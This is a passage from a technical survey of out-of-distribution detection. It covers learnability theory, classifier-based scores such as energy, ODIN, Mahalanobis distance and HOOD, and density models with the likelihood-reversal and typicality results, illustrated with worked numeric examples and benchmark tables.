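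(1 − π)(1 − λ/π) ≤ λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ π(1 − π).

When 10% of inputs are outliers, no learner can guarantee an expected error below 9%. Accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

The point y can have a label that never appears in training, so the example satisfies the label-disjoint definition. In an earlier version of their work, Fang and colleagues conjectured that OOD detection is learnable if the set of rules is learnable in the supervised sense and, for each domain, contains a rule that is nearly optimal on both ID inputs and outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri's example disproves this conjecture using only rules that each accept all but one of the numbers from 0 to 1, a set with a VC dimension of 1.

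### Conditions for success

Fang and colleagues also find cases in which learning succeeds, the clearest being a finite feature space, where only finitely many inputs are possible. They prove that, for disjoint supports, some fully connected network can learn OOD detection if and only if the feature space is finite. Every sufficiently larger network of the same type can then learn it too. The result also covers detectors that apply the softmax, temperature-scaled softmax or energy score to such a network, and a corresponding result holds for AUROC.

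A simple learner shows why a finite input space helps. With one training class, it memorises the training inputs and flags everything else. It never accepts an outlier, because the supports are disjoint, and the only ID inputs it rejects are those it has not yet seen. If N inputs are possible, the expected share of unseen ID inputs after n examples is at most N/(2.72n), which approaches zero as n grows. To accept arbitrary sets of inputs, the learner needs a very flexible set of rules. Fang and colleagues prove that, in the one-class case, this set must contain every possible rule except perhaps the one that flags everything.

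The theorem applies to digital images because they form a finite space, but its guarantee is of little practical use. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. Memorisation would need around 37 examples per possible image to guarantee an error below 1%. A network that generalises may need far fewer, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

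Other conditions limit the domains instead of the inputs. If the family contains only finitely many ID distributions, such as a fixed list of datasets, learning under the error measure is possible exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, one rule be nearly optimal on the ID inputs and on every outlier distribution paired with them. Fang and colleagues also prove a positive result for families in which the combined density of ID inputs and outliers has fixed upper and lower bounds, provided a perfect rule exists for each domain and the set of rules is not too flexible. The upper bound rules out the example above because outliers can no longer concentrate at a single point.

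### How much data is enough

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under uniform learnability, one limit on the number of examples needed for a given accuracy and confidence holds for the whole family of domains. Under non-uniform learnability, the weaker guarantee, the algorithm still reaches the target accuracy and stops, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the domain and has no limit known in advance, so a developer could not plan how much data to collect.

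Their results depend on how the ID and outlier distributions are arranged in space:

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for ID inputs or outliers | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a known maximum width |
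| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, two or more dimensions | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| The same, with a density for ID inputs | Possible | Not always possible, even with a known maximum width |

When the supports are more than τ apart, the learner can accept every point within τ of a training example. No outlier can be that close, so the only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the examples fill the ID support. The proof divides a space of n dimensions and maximum width R into fewer than (2√n · R/τ)^n small cubes and requires enough examples to reach all the cubes that matter. If R is ten times τ, this bound is 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10^18 in ten. The guarantee is uniform, but for images it would require far too many examples to be usable.

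A smoothness assumption can replace the distance τ. Either the outlier density or the ID density has to be Hölder continuous, which limits how quickly it can change from one point to the next. If the outlier density is smooth and outliers never occur at ID points, they must also be rare close to ID points, so a learner can safely accept small regions around its examples, much like a distance-based detector. If the ID density is smooth, the learner can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high, much like a density-based detector. Both methods require knowing in advance how smooth the density is.

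A convex support contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the learner can accept the convex hull of its examples, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This fails if nearly all the ID probability lies on the edge of a circle, because the hull is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, and the learner rejects ID inputs anywhere else on the edge. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density solves the problem, since a distribution with a density assigns zero probability to the edge.

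Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that non-uniform learnability may help explain why detectors work better in practice than the impossibility theorems imply. They acknowledge that practical detectors often differ from their algorithms. Their theory also evaluates a learner by its performance on the worst domain in the family, whereas a benchmark uses a few datasets that weren't chosen to make the learner fail. The positive theorems are therefore better evidence about which properties of data make detection possible than about why any particular detector succeeds.

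### What disjoint labels provide

The two bodies of theory differ in what they assume the detector knows. Zhang and colleagues assume it knows p perfectly and study which outliers it could still miss. Fang and colleagues, like Garov and Chaudhuri, study what can be learned from samples alone.

Disjoint labels help with the first problem if each input has exactly one correct class, because the supports are then disjoint and a perfect model of p is a perfect detector. They help much less with the second. An outlier with a new label can still be close to the training data, and outliers can still be concentrated in a gap between training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri's main theorems do not use class labels, so the guarantees cover sketches of cats that are far enough from photographs of cats, just as they would cover airplanes.

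Garov and Chaudhuri show that when ID inputs and outliers have disjoint supports, a learner can train a detector without labels and a classifier with them, then combine the two. When the supports overlap, training the two separately can increase the error. In their example, two equally common training classes and the outliers all have the same input distribution, and 40% of test inputs are outliers. The detector trained without labels accepts every input because most are ID, and the classifier then guesses between the two classes, for a total error of 70%. Flagging every input as an outlier would lower the error to 60%, because each training class makes up only 30% of test inputs.

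Labels also influence which features a model learns. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that a class of methods that train without labels must fail when their training objective is independent of the labels that define the ID data. For instance, a model that learns only about the backgrounds of photographs can't detect that an animal is new if every animal appears against the same range of backgrounds. Training with labels avoids this failure but can cause a similar one. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, so the classifier's features kept little of the difference between them, and a detector based on distances between those features had an AUROC of 0.537.

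Data from the place where the detector will work can supply what the training set lacks. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study systems that abstain both on outliers and on ID inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. They prove that such a system is not PAC learnable from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions, and propose adding an unlabelled mixture of ID inputs and outliers. If the mixture m contains a share π of outliers, then

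m(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x).

The left side increases with the likelihood ratio q/p. A model that learns to distinguish the mixture from the training data can therefore rank inputs optimally, even if nobody has labelled the outliers or knows how many there are. This guarantee covers only outliers like those in the mixture, not new kinds that appear later.

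## Detectors built on a classifier

A classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features. A final layer combines the features into one raw number per class, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can compute its score from the features, the logits or the probabilities. Many detectors use an already trained classifier without changing it, so they need little extra compute. They differ mainly in how much of the information inside the classifier they use.

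### Scores from probabilities and logits

The maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the least. If f_i(x) is the logit of class i, the score is

s(x) = max_i exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (10, 7, 7) and another the logits (4, 1, 1). The top class leads by 3 in both cases, so both images score 1/(1 + 2e⁻³), or 0.91. If high logits mean the classifier has found strong evidence for a familiar class, the first image is more likely to be in-distribution, but no threshold on the softmax score can separate the two.

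The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps the overall level of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)).

The energies of the two images are −10.1 and −4.1, and the detector flags inputs with high energy. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to the top logit with its sign reversed. Liu and colleagues show how this relates to softmax:

log s(x) = E(x) + max_i f_i(x).

For the two images, the right side is −10.1 + 10 and −4.1 + 4, and both equal −0.1. ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference. In a real case, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave softmax scores of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

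Liu and colleagues expect ID inputs to have low energy because training raises the logit of the correct class, which then dominates the sum. But ordinary training does not guarantee this, so the evidence for energy is mostly experimental. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and six sets of outliers, energy lowered the average FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted) from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On photographs of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, so which score is better there depends on the threshold.

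ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax score but changes its inputs in two ways. One is to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

The temperature T is typically set as high as 1,000, which makes all the class probabilities nearly equal. The small differences that remain rank inputs in a different order than at T = 1. The score at T = 1 depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, while at a high temperature it depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others.

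A dog photograph with logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck has a softmax score of 0.88. This is lower than the score of the image with logits (10, 7, 7), because the cat logit is close to the dog logit. However, the average gap between the largest logit and the others is 6 instead of 3, so the dog photograph scores higher at T = 1,000. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a real dog photograph from CIFAR-10, whose logit for dog was close to the one for cat but far above the one for truck. In an outlier with one high logit, the other logits were all close together.

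| Logits | Softmax score | Softmax score at T = 1,000 | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 7, 7) | 0.91 | 0.3340 | 10 | −10.1 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.91 | 0.3340 | 4 | −4.1 |
| (10, 8, 0) | 0.88 | 0.3347 | 10 | −10.1 |

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that later studies attributed ODIN's success to a return from probabilities to logits, which led other researchers to use the largest logit as a score. ODIN's temperature scaling is only a partial return, because the score still depends only on the differences between logits. For example, the logits (10, 7, 7) and (4, 1, 1) get the same score at any temperature T.

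ODIN's other change is to adjust the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

Each pixel value moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. This raises the log of the score by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this gradient tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores rise more and the gap widens. They chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each set of outliers, but report that the choice of outliers for tuning mattered little.

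With both changes, the share of outliers accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on small crops of ImageNet photographs. The improvement was much smaller in a harder test, where Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, compared with a fall from 72.9% to 22.7% for the same classifier on the ImageNet crops. The held-out classes are new, but their images come from the same source as the training data. Much of ODIN's advantage may therefore come from differences in how images look, even though researchers usually present it as a detector of new classes.

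### Distance from the training features

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take their score from the features instead. Let φ(x) be the features of x, μ_c the average features of training class c, and Σ a covariance matrix shared by all the classes, which records how features vary around their class averages. The score is

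M(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, M(x) ranks inputs in the same order as their density under the nearest class. The method is therefore a small density model built on a classifier's features.

The inverse covariance scales distance in each direction by how much the features usually vary in that direction. Suppose features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 2 units from the class average has a squared distance of 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 16 if in the second. Deviations therefore count the most in directions where the training features barely vary, whether or not those directions help to identify outliers.

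The full method also adjusts the input slightly, as ODIN does, but towards the nearest class. It computes M(x) at several layers of the network and combines the results with learned weights. Its ranking against other detectors varies by dataset. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance did much better than the energy score on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR95 of 54.0% against 73.6%, but slightly worse on CIFAR-10. When Lin and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain softmax score, at 79.7% against 62.8%.

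### Training with example outliers

None of these scores changes how the classifier learns. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds a second set of images to training and rewards the classifier for being uncertain about them. For K classes, the loss is

L = E_in[−log p(y|x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x′)].

The first term is the usual classification loss on ID images x with labels y. The second term, weighted by λ, applies to outliers x′, which need no labels. It is smallest when the classifier gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. With three classes, the second term before weighting is 2.10 for an outlier with probabilities of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and log 3, or 1.10, for one with equal probabilities.

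Hendrycks and colleagues keep the training outliers separate from the test outliers, because nobody knows in advance which outliers a system will encounter. The method works only if what the classifier learns from one set of outliers helps it detect others, which they found it often does.

This loss depends only on probabilities, so it cannot control the level of the logits. Liu and colleagues replace the second term with a penalty on energy:

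max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))².

The penalty is zero when ID energies are below m_in and outlier energies are above m_out. With m_in = −9 and m_out = −5, an ID image with an energy of −10.1 adds nothing, but an outlier with the same energy adds 5.1², or about 26. Training with this penalty pushes the energies of familiar images below those of outliers, an ordering that ordinary training does not guarantee.

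Both methods improved detection when Liu and colleagues trained them on a large collection of web images with CIFAR images removed. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy penalty, compared with 33.0% for the energy score alone. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 58.1%, 47.6% and 73.6%.

### HOOD: a penalty on dependence

HOOD, the method of Lin and colleagues, also trains with example outliers, but it penalises statistical dependence between the features of ID images and those of outliers rather than training for equal probabilities. Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. The idea comes from the label-disjoint definition, under which outliers belong to entirely different classes, so the features of an ID image should reveal little about those of an outlier.

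Each training step starts with N ID images and N outliers, arranged in pairs (x₁, a₁), …, (x_N, a_N). The network computes features z_i for each ID image and g_i for each outlier. It then compares every ID image in the batch with every other:

K_z(i, j) = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²).

The result is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. A second matrix, K_g, does the same for the outliers. The penalty is an estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

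HSIC = tr(K_z H K_g H) / (N − 1)².

The matrix H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The estimate is large when ID images with similar features tend to have partners that also resemble each other. With a suitable similarity function, the true HSIC is zero exactly when the two sets of features are independent. The total loss is

L = L_cls + λ · HSIC,

where L_cls is the classification loss on the ID images, which stops the network from satisfying the penalty by learning nothing. For CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues set λ to 1 and σ to 5. Each batch had 128 ID images and 256 outliers, so they paired the ID images with each half of the outliers in turn and averaged the two penalties.

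At test time there is only one input, so HSIC cannot be the score. HOOD instead compares the input's features with the average features of each training class:

Q(x) = max_c |μ_cᵀ φ(x)|.

The detector flags x when Q(x) is low. Lin and colleagues reason that zero HSIC implies zero linear correlation, so a strong correlation with any training class is a sign that x is in-distribution.

### Why Lin and colleagues rejected a distance penalty

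A more obvious penalty would push the features of outliers away from those of ID images. Training could do this by increasing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between p(z) and p(g), which measures how far apart the two distributions are. This would apply the input-distribution definition, p(a) ≠ p(x), to features instead of images.

Lin and colleagues reject MMD for two reasons. Features can have separate distributions without belonging to separate classes, so a large MMD does not imply that Y_in ∩ Y_out = ∅. Features with separate distributions can also be completely dependent on each other. In their example, z = 10000 − 3g, the values of z and g may be far apart even though each z determines its g exactly.

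The argument is weaker than it looks, because independence does not imply different classes either. Two separately drawn batches of cat photographs are independent, yet both show cats. In the example z = 10000 − 3g, z depends entirely on g, but if their ranges did not overlap, a detector could easily tell from a single value which group an input belonged to. The label-disjoint definition therefore motivates HOOD's penalty but does not favor it over other penalties, so the choice between HSIC and MMD has to rest on experiments.

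The 2022 results on CIFAR-100 favour HSIC. They are averages over five sets of outliers: textures, house numbers, two collections of scenes, and CIFAR-10.

| Method | Real outliers in training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 65.8% | 74.8% |
| HOOD with distorted ID images as outliers | No | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 61.4% | 80.8% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 47.6% | 86.8% |
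| Energy penalty | Yes | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| HOOD | Yes | 43.8% | 87.9% |
| HOOD with augmentation | Yes | 34.4% | 88.4% |

Lin and colleagues refer to the outlier exposure paper for their metrics, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers. These figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

The MMD penalty barely improved on the softmax score. Lin and colleagues conclude that separating ID images from one set of outliers does not help much with other sets. With Tiny-ImageNet as the training data, however, the MMD penalty had an FPR95 of 0.8%, better than the 7.8% of outlier exposure.

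Plain HOOD roughly matched the energy penalty. It took a clear lead only with augmentation, which randomly distorts the training outliers to make them more varied. Augmentation made outlier exposure worse, raising its FPR95 to 58.2%. Much of HOOD's advantage comes from how it scores inputs at test time. With the ordinary softmax score, HOOD with augmentation had an FPR95 of 45.1%, only 2.6 points better than plain outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved to 40.7% when it used HOOD's test score, which beats plain HOOD.

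### What the penalty measures

There is also reason to doubt that HOOD's training works by making features independent. If training draws ID images and outliers separately and pairs them at random, their features are independent whatever the network's weights, apart from small effects of layers that mix information across a batch, so the true HSIC is already zero before training begins. Lin and colleagues do not present this argument, which is a deduction from the formula.

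The estimate from a batch is still positive, because some similarities line up by chance. Its average over all possible ways of pairing the same images is

(1 − k_z)(1 − k_g) / (N − 1),

where k_z is the average similarity between two different ID images in the batch, and k_g is the same for outliers. With N = 128, this is at most 0.008. The network can reduce it by making ID features more alike, but the classification loss works against that. It can also make the outliers' features more alike, and no other term in the loss directly opposes this. If k_z is 0.2, raising k_g from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the average penalty from 0.0050 to 0.0006.

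On this account, the penalty mainly gathers outliers into a small region of feature space. It could do this by shrinking all their features towards zero, which would also lower Q(x) for outliers and could explain why HOOD's score suits its training. Lin and colleagues found that HSIC was lower after HOOD's training than after other methods, but that is consistent with both explanations. Training with a penalty on only the spread of the outliers' features could distinguish between them. If that works as well as HOOD, independence is not the reason for HOOD's success. The argument would not apply to distorted ID images paired with their originals, because those pairs are dependent.

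### Features the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues argue that changing the score cannot fully fix classifier-based detectors, because training a classifier does not require it to learn what distinguishes outliers from its training classes. Their classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes, even though its features hardly separated cats from dogs.

To find out whether larger models have the same problem, Li and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to compute the features of ID images and outliers. They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the two groups of features apart. The oracle has a large advantage over any ordinary detector because it learns from examples of the same outliers that it later has to detect. Its error on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs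 from new classes, was still over 5% (measured as 1 minus the AUROC), even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, though strictly it is a limit for linear detectors that use the final features. A detector with a curved boundary, or one that uses earlier layers, might do better.

Ordinary detectors performed well below the oracle, so they also miss differences that the features do contain. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to irrelevant features. When they reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for the outliers being tested, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so a developer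 who does not know which outliers to expect cannot choose the right directions.

This second problem affects any detector designed without knowledge of the outlier distribution, not just classifiers. The best score always depends on that distribution, so such a detector will give some features the wrong weight. The missing features are a more specific objection to classifiers, because they result from training a model only to separate its own classes.

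*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports the same gap between what features contain and what detectors find, in a study of 19 settings with images, documents and text. A linear reader trained on labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data closed the gap. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, for example, the reader reached 0.88 while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

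Balachandran also found a very low score caused by a mistake in a test on scanned documents. The test used memos as outliers, and a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. But the classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector's ID data included them, so under the label-disjoint definition memos were not outliers and the detector was right to accept them. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 0.911. A very low AUROC therefore does not always support the criticism by Li and colleagues.

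### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues' other objection is to scores based on logits. These scores measure how uncertain the label is, but a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input or confident about an unfamiliar one.

A good classifier should be uncertain how to label some ID images, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects, each with its own class. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID inputs, the logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

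A classifier can also label an outlier with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. Larger models failed in a similar way on photographs of striped textures, where all the logit-based scores performed close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of outliers, detectors using the softmax score accepted 66.5% of outliers on average when set to accept 95% of ID images. Detectors using the largest logit, the energy score or an entropy-based score all accepted more than 60%.

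Their example from language is less convincing. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test data, but accepted about 95% of the outliers from SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so its sentences are outliers under the input-distribution definition but not under the label-disjoint one, and a good classifier should label them confidently. The result shows that logit-based scores are poor at detecting a change of source, but not that they miss new classes.

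### Attempts at a repair

Outlier exposure teaches the classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, which seems to address these objections. Li and colleagues found that it improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. However, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift, for example when images were blurred or came from other collections.

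Liu and colleagues found that outlier exposure raised the error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.30% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because Liu and colleagues tested only on ordinary CIFAR images. They also fine-tuned a trained classifier for 10 passes through the data, while Li and colleagues trained theirs from scratch for 100.

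The choice of outliers may have reduced accuracy further. Li and colleagues took their training outliers from TIN-597, a collection of ImageNet photographs, and two of their three accuracy tests, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain ImageNet photographs of CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier that learns to be uncertain about anything that looks like an ImageNet photograph would do badly on both. This explanation is untested. More generally, example outliers usually differ from the training data in both class and appearance, and the loss function does not specify which difference the classifier should use. A detector meant to follow the label-disjoint definition may therefore partly follow the other one.

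Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class is learned from outliers the developer thought of, so it is unreliable for outliers that don't resemble them.

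Another proposal is to measure the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, either with Bayesian methods or by comparing several networks, in the hope that different plausible models will make different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. But this uncertainty shrinks as the amount of ID data grows, while outliers remain just as possible. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it became worse at detecting outliers with more training data. Their objection is weaker in practice because it assumes that the extra data removes all uncertainty about the parameters, which rarely happens in large networks.

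Larger models and broader training help. The improvement was especially large on ImageNet-OOD for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger collection with about 22,000 classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from that collection, so these models had already seen the classes that were supposed to be new. This supports the diagnosis that the features were missing, because the models could detect the outliers once their training had led them to learn the relevant differences.

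### Classifier-based detectors in 2026

Recent detectors still use classifiers, but some use more than the logits. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that several popular methods depend on the type of network. One of them, SCALE, multiplies all the final features by a factor based on the ratio of their total to the total of the largest ones. This works if no feature is negative, as in many older networks. Newer networks often have negative features, which can make the totals small or even negative and the factor meaningless. ASH-S, which uses the same factor and also sets small features to zero, fails even more badly.

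Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, avoids the factor. It sorts the features of each ID training image by size and averages the sorted lists to get a standard profile. For a new input, it replaces the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. If the profile is (3, 1, 0.5), the features (0.2, 5, 1) become (0.5, 3, 1). The classifier then computes its logits from the new features, and the detector applies an ordinary score.

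| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

The figures are average AUROCs for three ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 is the oldest design, and the other two have features that can be negative. SCALE is best on ResNet-50, but RAS is far more consistent across the three. After the replacement, every input has the same set of feature values in a different order, so the score no longer depends on the features' overall size. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the energy score, which is that much of its signal comes from overall size. Overall size may be informative only in some networks.

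*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing features more directly by using the classifier's earlier layers. Its method, SAID, trains a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers. Each autoencoder learns to reconstruct its layer's output from a small number of active units. For a new image, SAID compares the active units with the average for the class the classifier predicts, then averages the similarity over the layers.

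On a ViT-B/16 classifier, SAID averaged an AUROC of 92.4% over eight sets of outliers from new classes, compared with 89.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 70.8% for energy. Adding earlier layers improved the results on every dataset. The earlier layers therefore contain at least some of the information that the final features lack, so the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible is not a limit on the whole network.

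The improvement was much smaller when the new classes closely resembled the training classes, as in SSB-Hard. On that test, SAID reached 72.6% with ViT-B/16, the same as an older variant of Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-50 it reached only 64.3%, while the energy score reached 72.1%. Earlier layers were most useful for textures and for corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs, which differ visibly from the training data. For NINCO, another set of new classes, the final layer worked best. The information Karmacharya and colleagues recover from earlier layers seems to be more about how an image looks than about its class.

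## Detectors built on a model of the inputs

A density-based detector models the distribution of the training inputs without using their labels. The developer fits a model p(x) by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that maximize the average log p(x) over the training inputs. The detector flags any new input whose log p(x) falls below a threshold.

For images, researchers have mostly used three kinds of model. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a short code and gives an approximate likelihood. A normalizing flow such as GLOW uses a reversible function f to turn an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, and training pushes z towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Its log-density is

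log p(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is high when z lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Papers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower value means a higher likelihood.

### The likelihood reversal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained GLOW on standard image collections and found that it often gave outliers a higher likelihood than the training data. SVHN contains images of house numbers, FashionMNIST small grey pictures of clothing, and MNIST handwritten digits.

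| GLOW trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | A single flat colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. The density of a typical house number is therefore about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, and a detector that flags low likelihoods does far worse than chance. When GLOW is trained on house numbers instead, it does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

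PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal. Averaging the likelihoods of five GLOW models did not remove it, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout training. In GLOW, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, so the volume term caused the reversal. But when Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of GLOW whose volume term is the same for every image, house numbers still scored higher.

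Their partial explanation is that house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs. If the training distribution p* and the outlier distribution q have the same mean x₀, then approximately

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ tr(∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*)),

where each Σ is a covariance matrix and ∇² log p is the curvature of the model's log-density. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so outliers that vary less than the training data score higher. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN has less variance. For the constant-volume GLOW, the formula never favours CIFAR-10, whatever the model's weights. It also predicts that moving pixel values towards middle grey should raise the likelihood of any image collection, and this happened with both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The approximation is crude, and this simple form of it does not cover ordinary GLOW.

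### Typical sets

The reversal can occur even with a perfect model. Suppose each ID input is a list of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers have the same mean but variance 1/4. Under the true ID density, the outliers' average log-density is higher than the ID inputs' by ½(1 − ¼) = 0.375 per number, or 1,152 in total.

In many dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain almost none of the probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but the region around the centre is so small that samples practically never land there. Their distance from the centre is almost always close to √3,072, or about 55. Nearly all the probability therefore lies in a thin shell, which is the typical set of this distribution. More generally, the typical set contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is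 close to its average, the entropy H.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers score highly because they lie in a dense region outside the typical set. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers despite their high likelihood. Their typicality test flags a batch of M inputs when

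|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H|

is large, using the average over the training data as an estimate of H. With M = 1, this amounts to flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low.

With GLOW trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did much worse when the outliers had ordinary likelihoods, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images in each. For GLOW trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the likelihoods of CelebA and CIFAR images overlapped so closely that no threshold could separate them. Testing in batches is also of limited use in practice, because real inputs rarely arrive in groups that are entirely ID or entirely outliers.

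Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, adapted the idea to single images. A typicality test on z needs a model that turns ID images into independent numbers, which is hard to achieve. They ask only for white noise, meaning numbers that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, and the scaled prediction errors of a good model are white noise on ID images. On outliers, the errors tend to keep some of the image's structure. The score is the Box–Pierce statistic,

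Q = d · Σ_l ρ_l²,

where d is the number of pixel values and ρ_l is the correlation between errors that are l positions apart. A high Q indicates an outlier. The version for images uses only vertical offsets, since other correlations mostly add noise.

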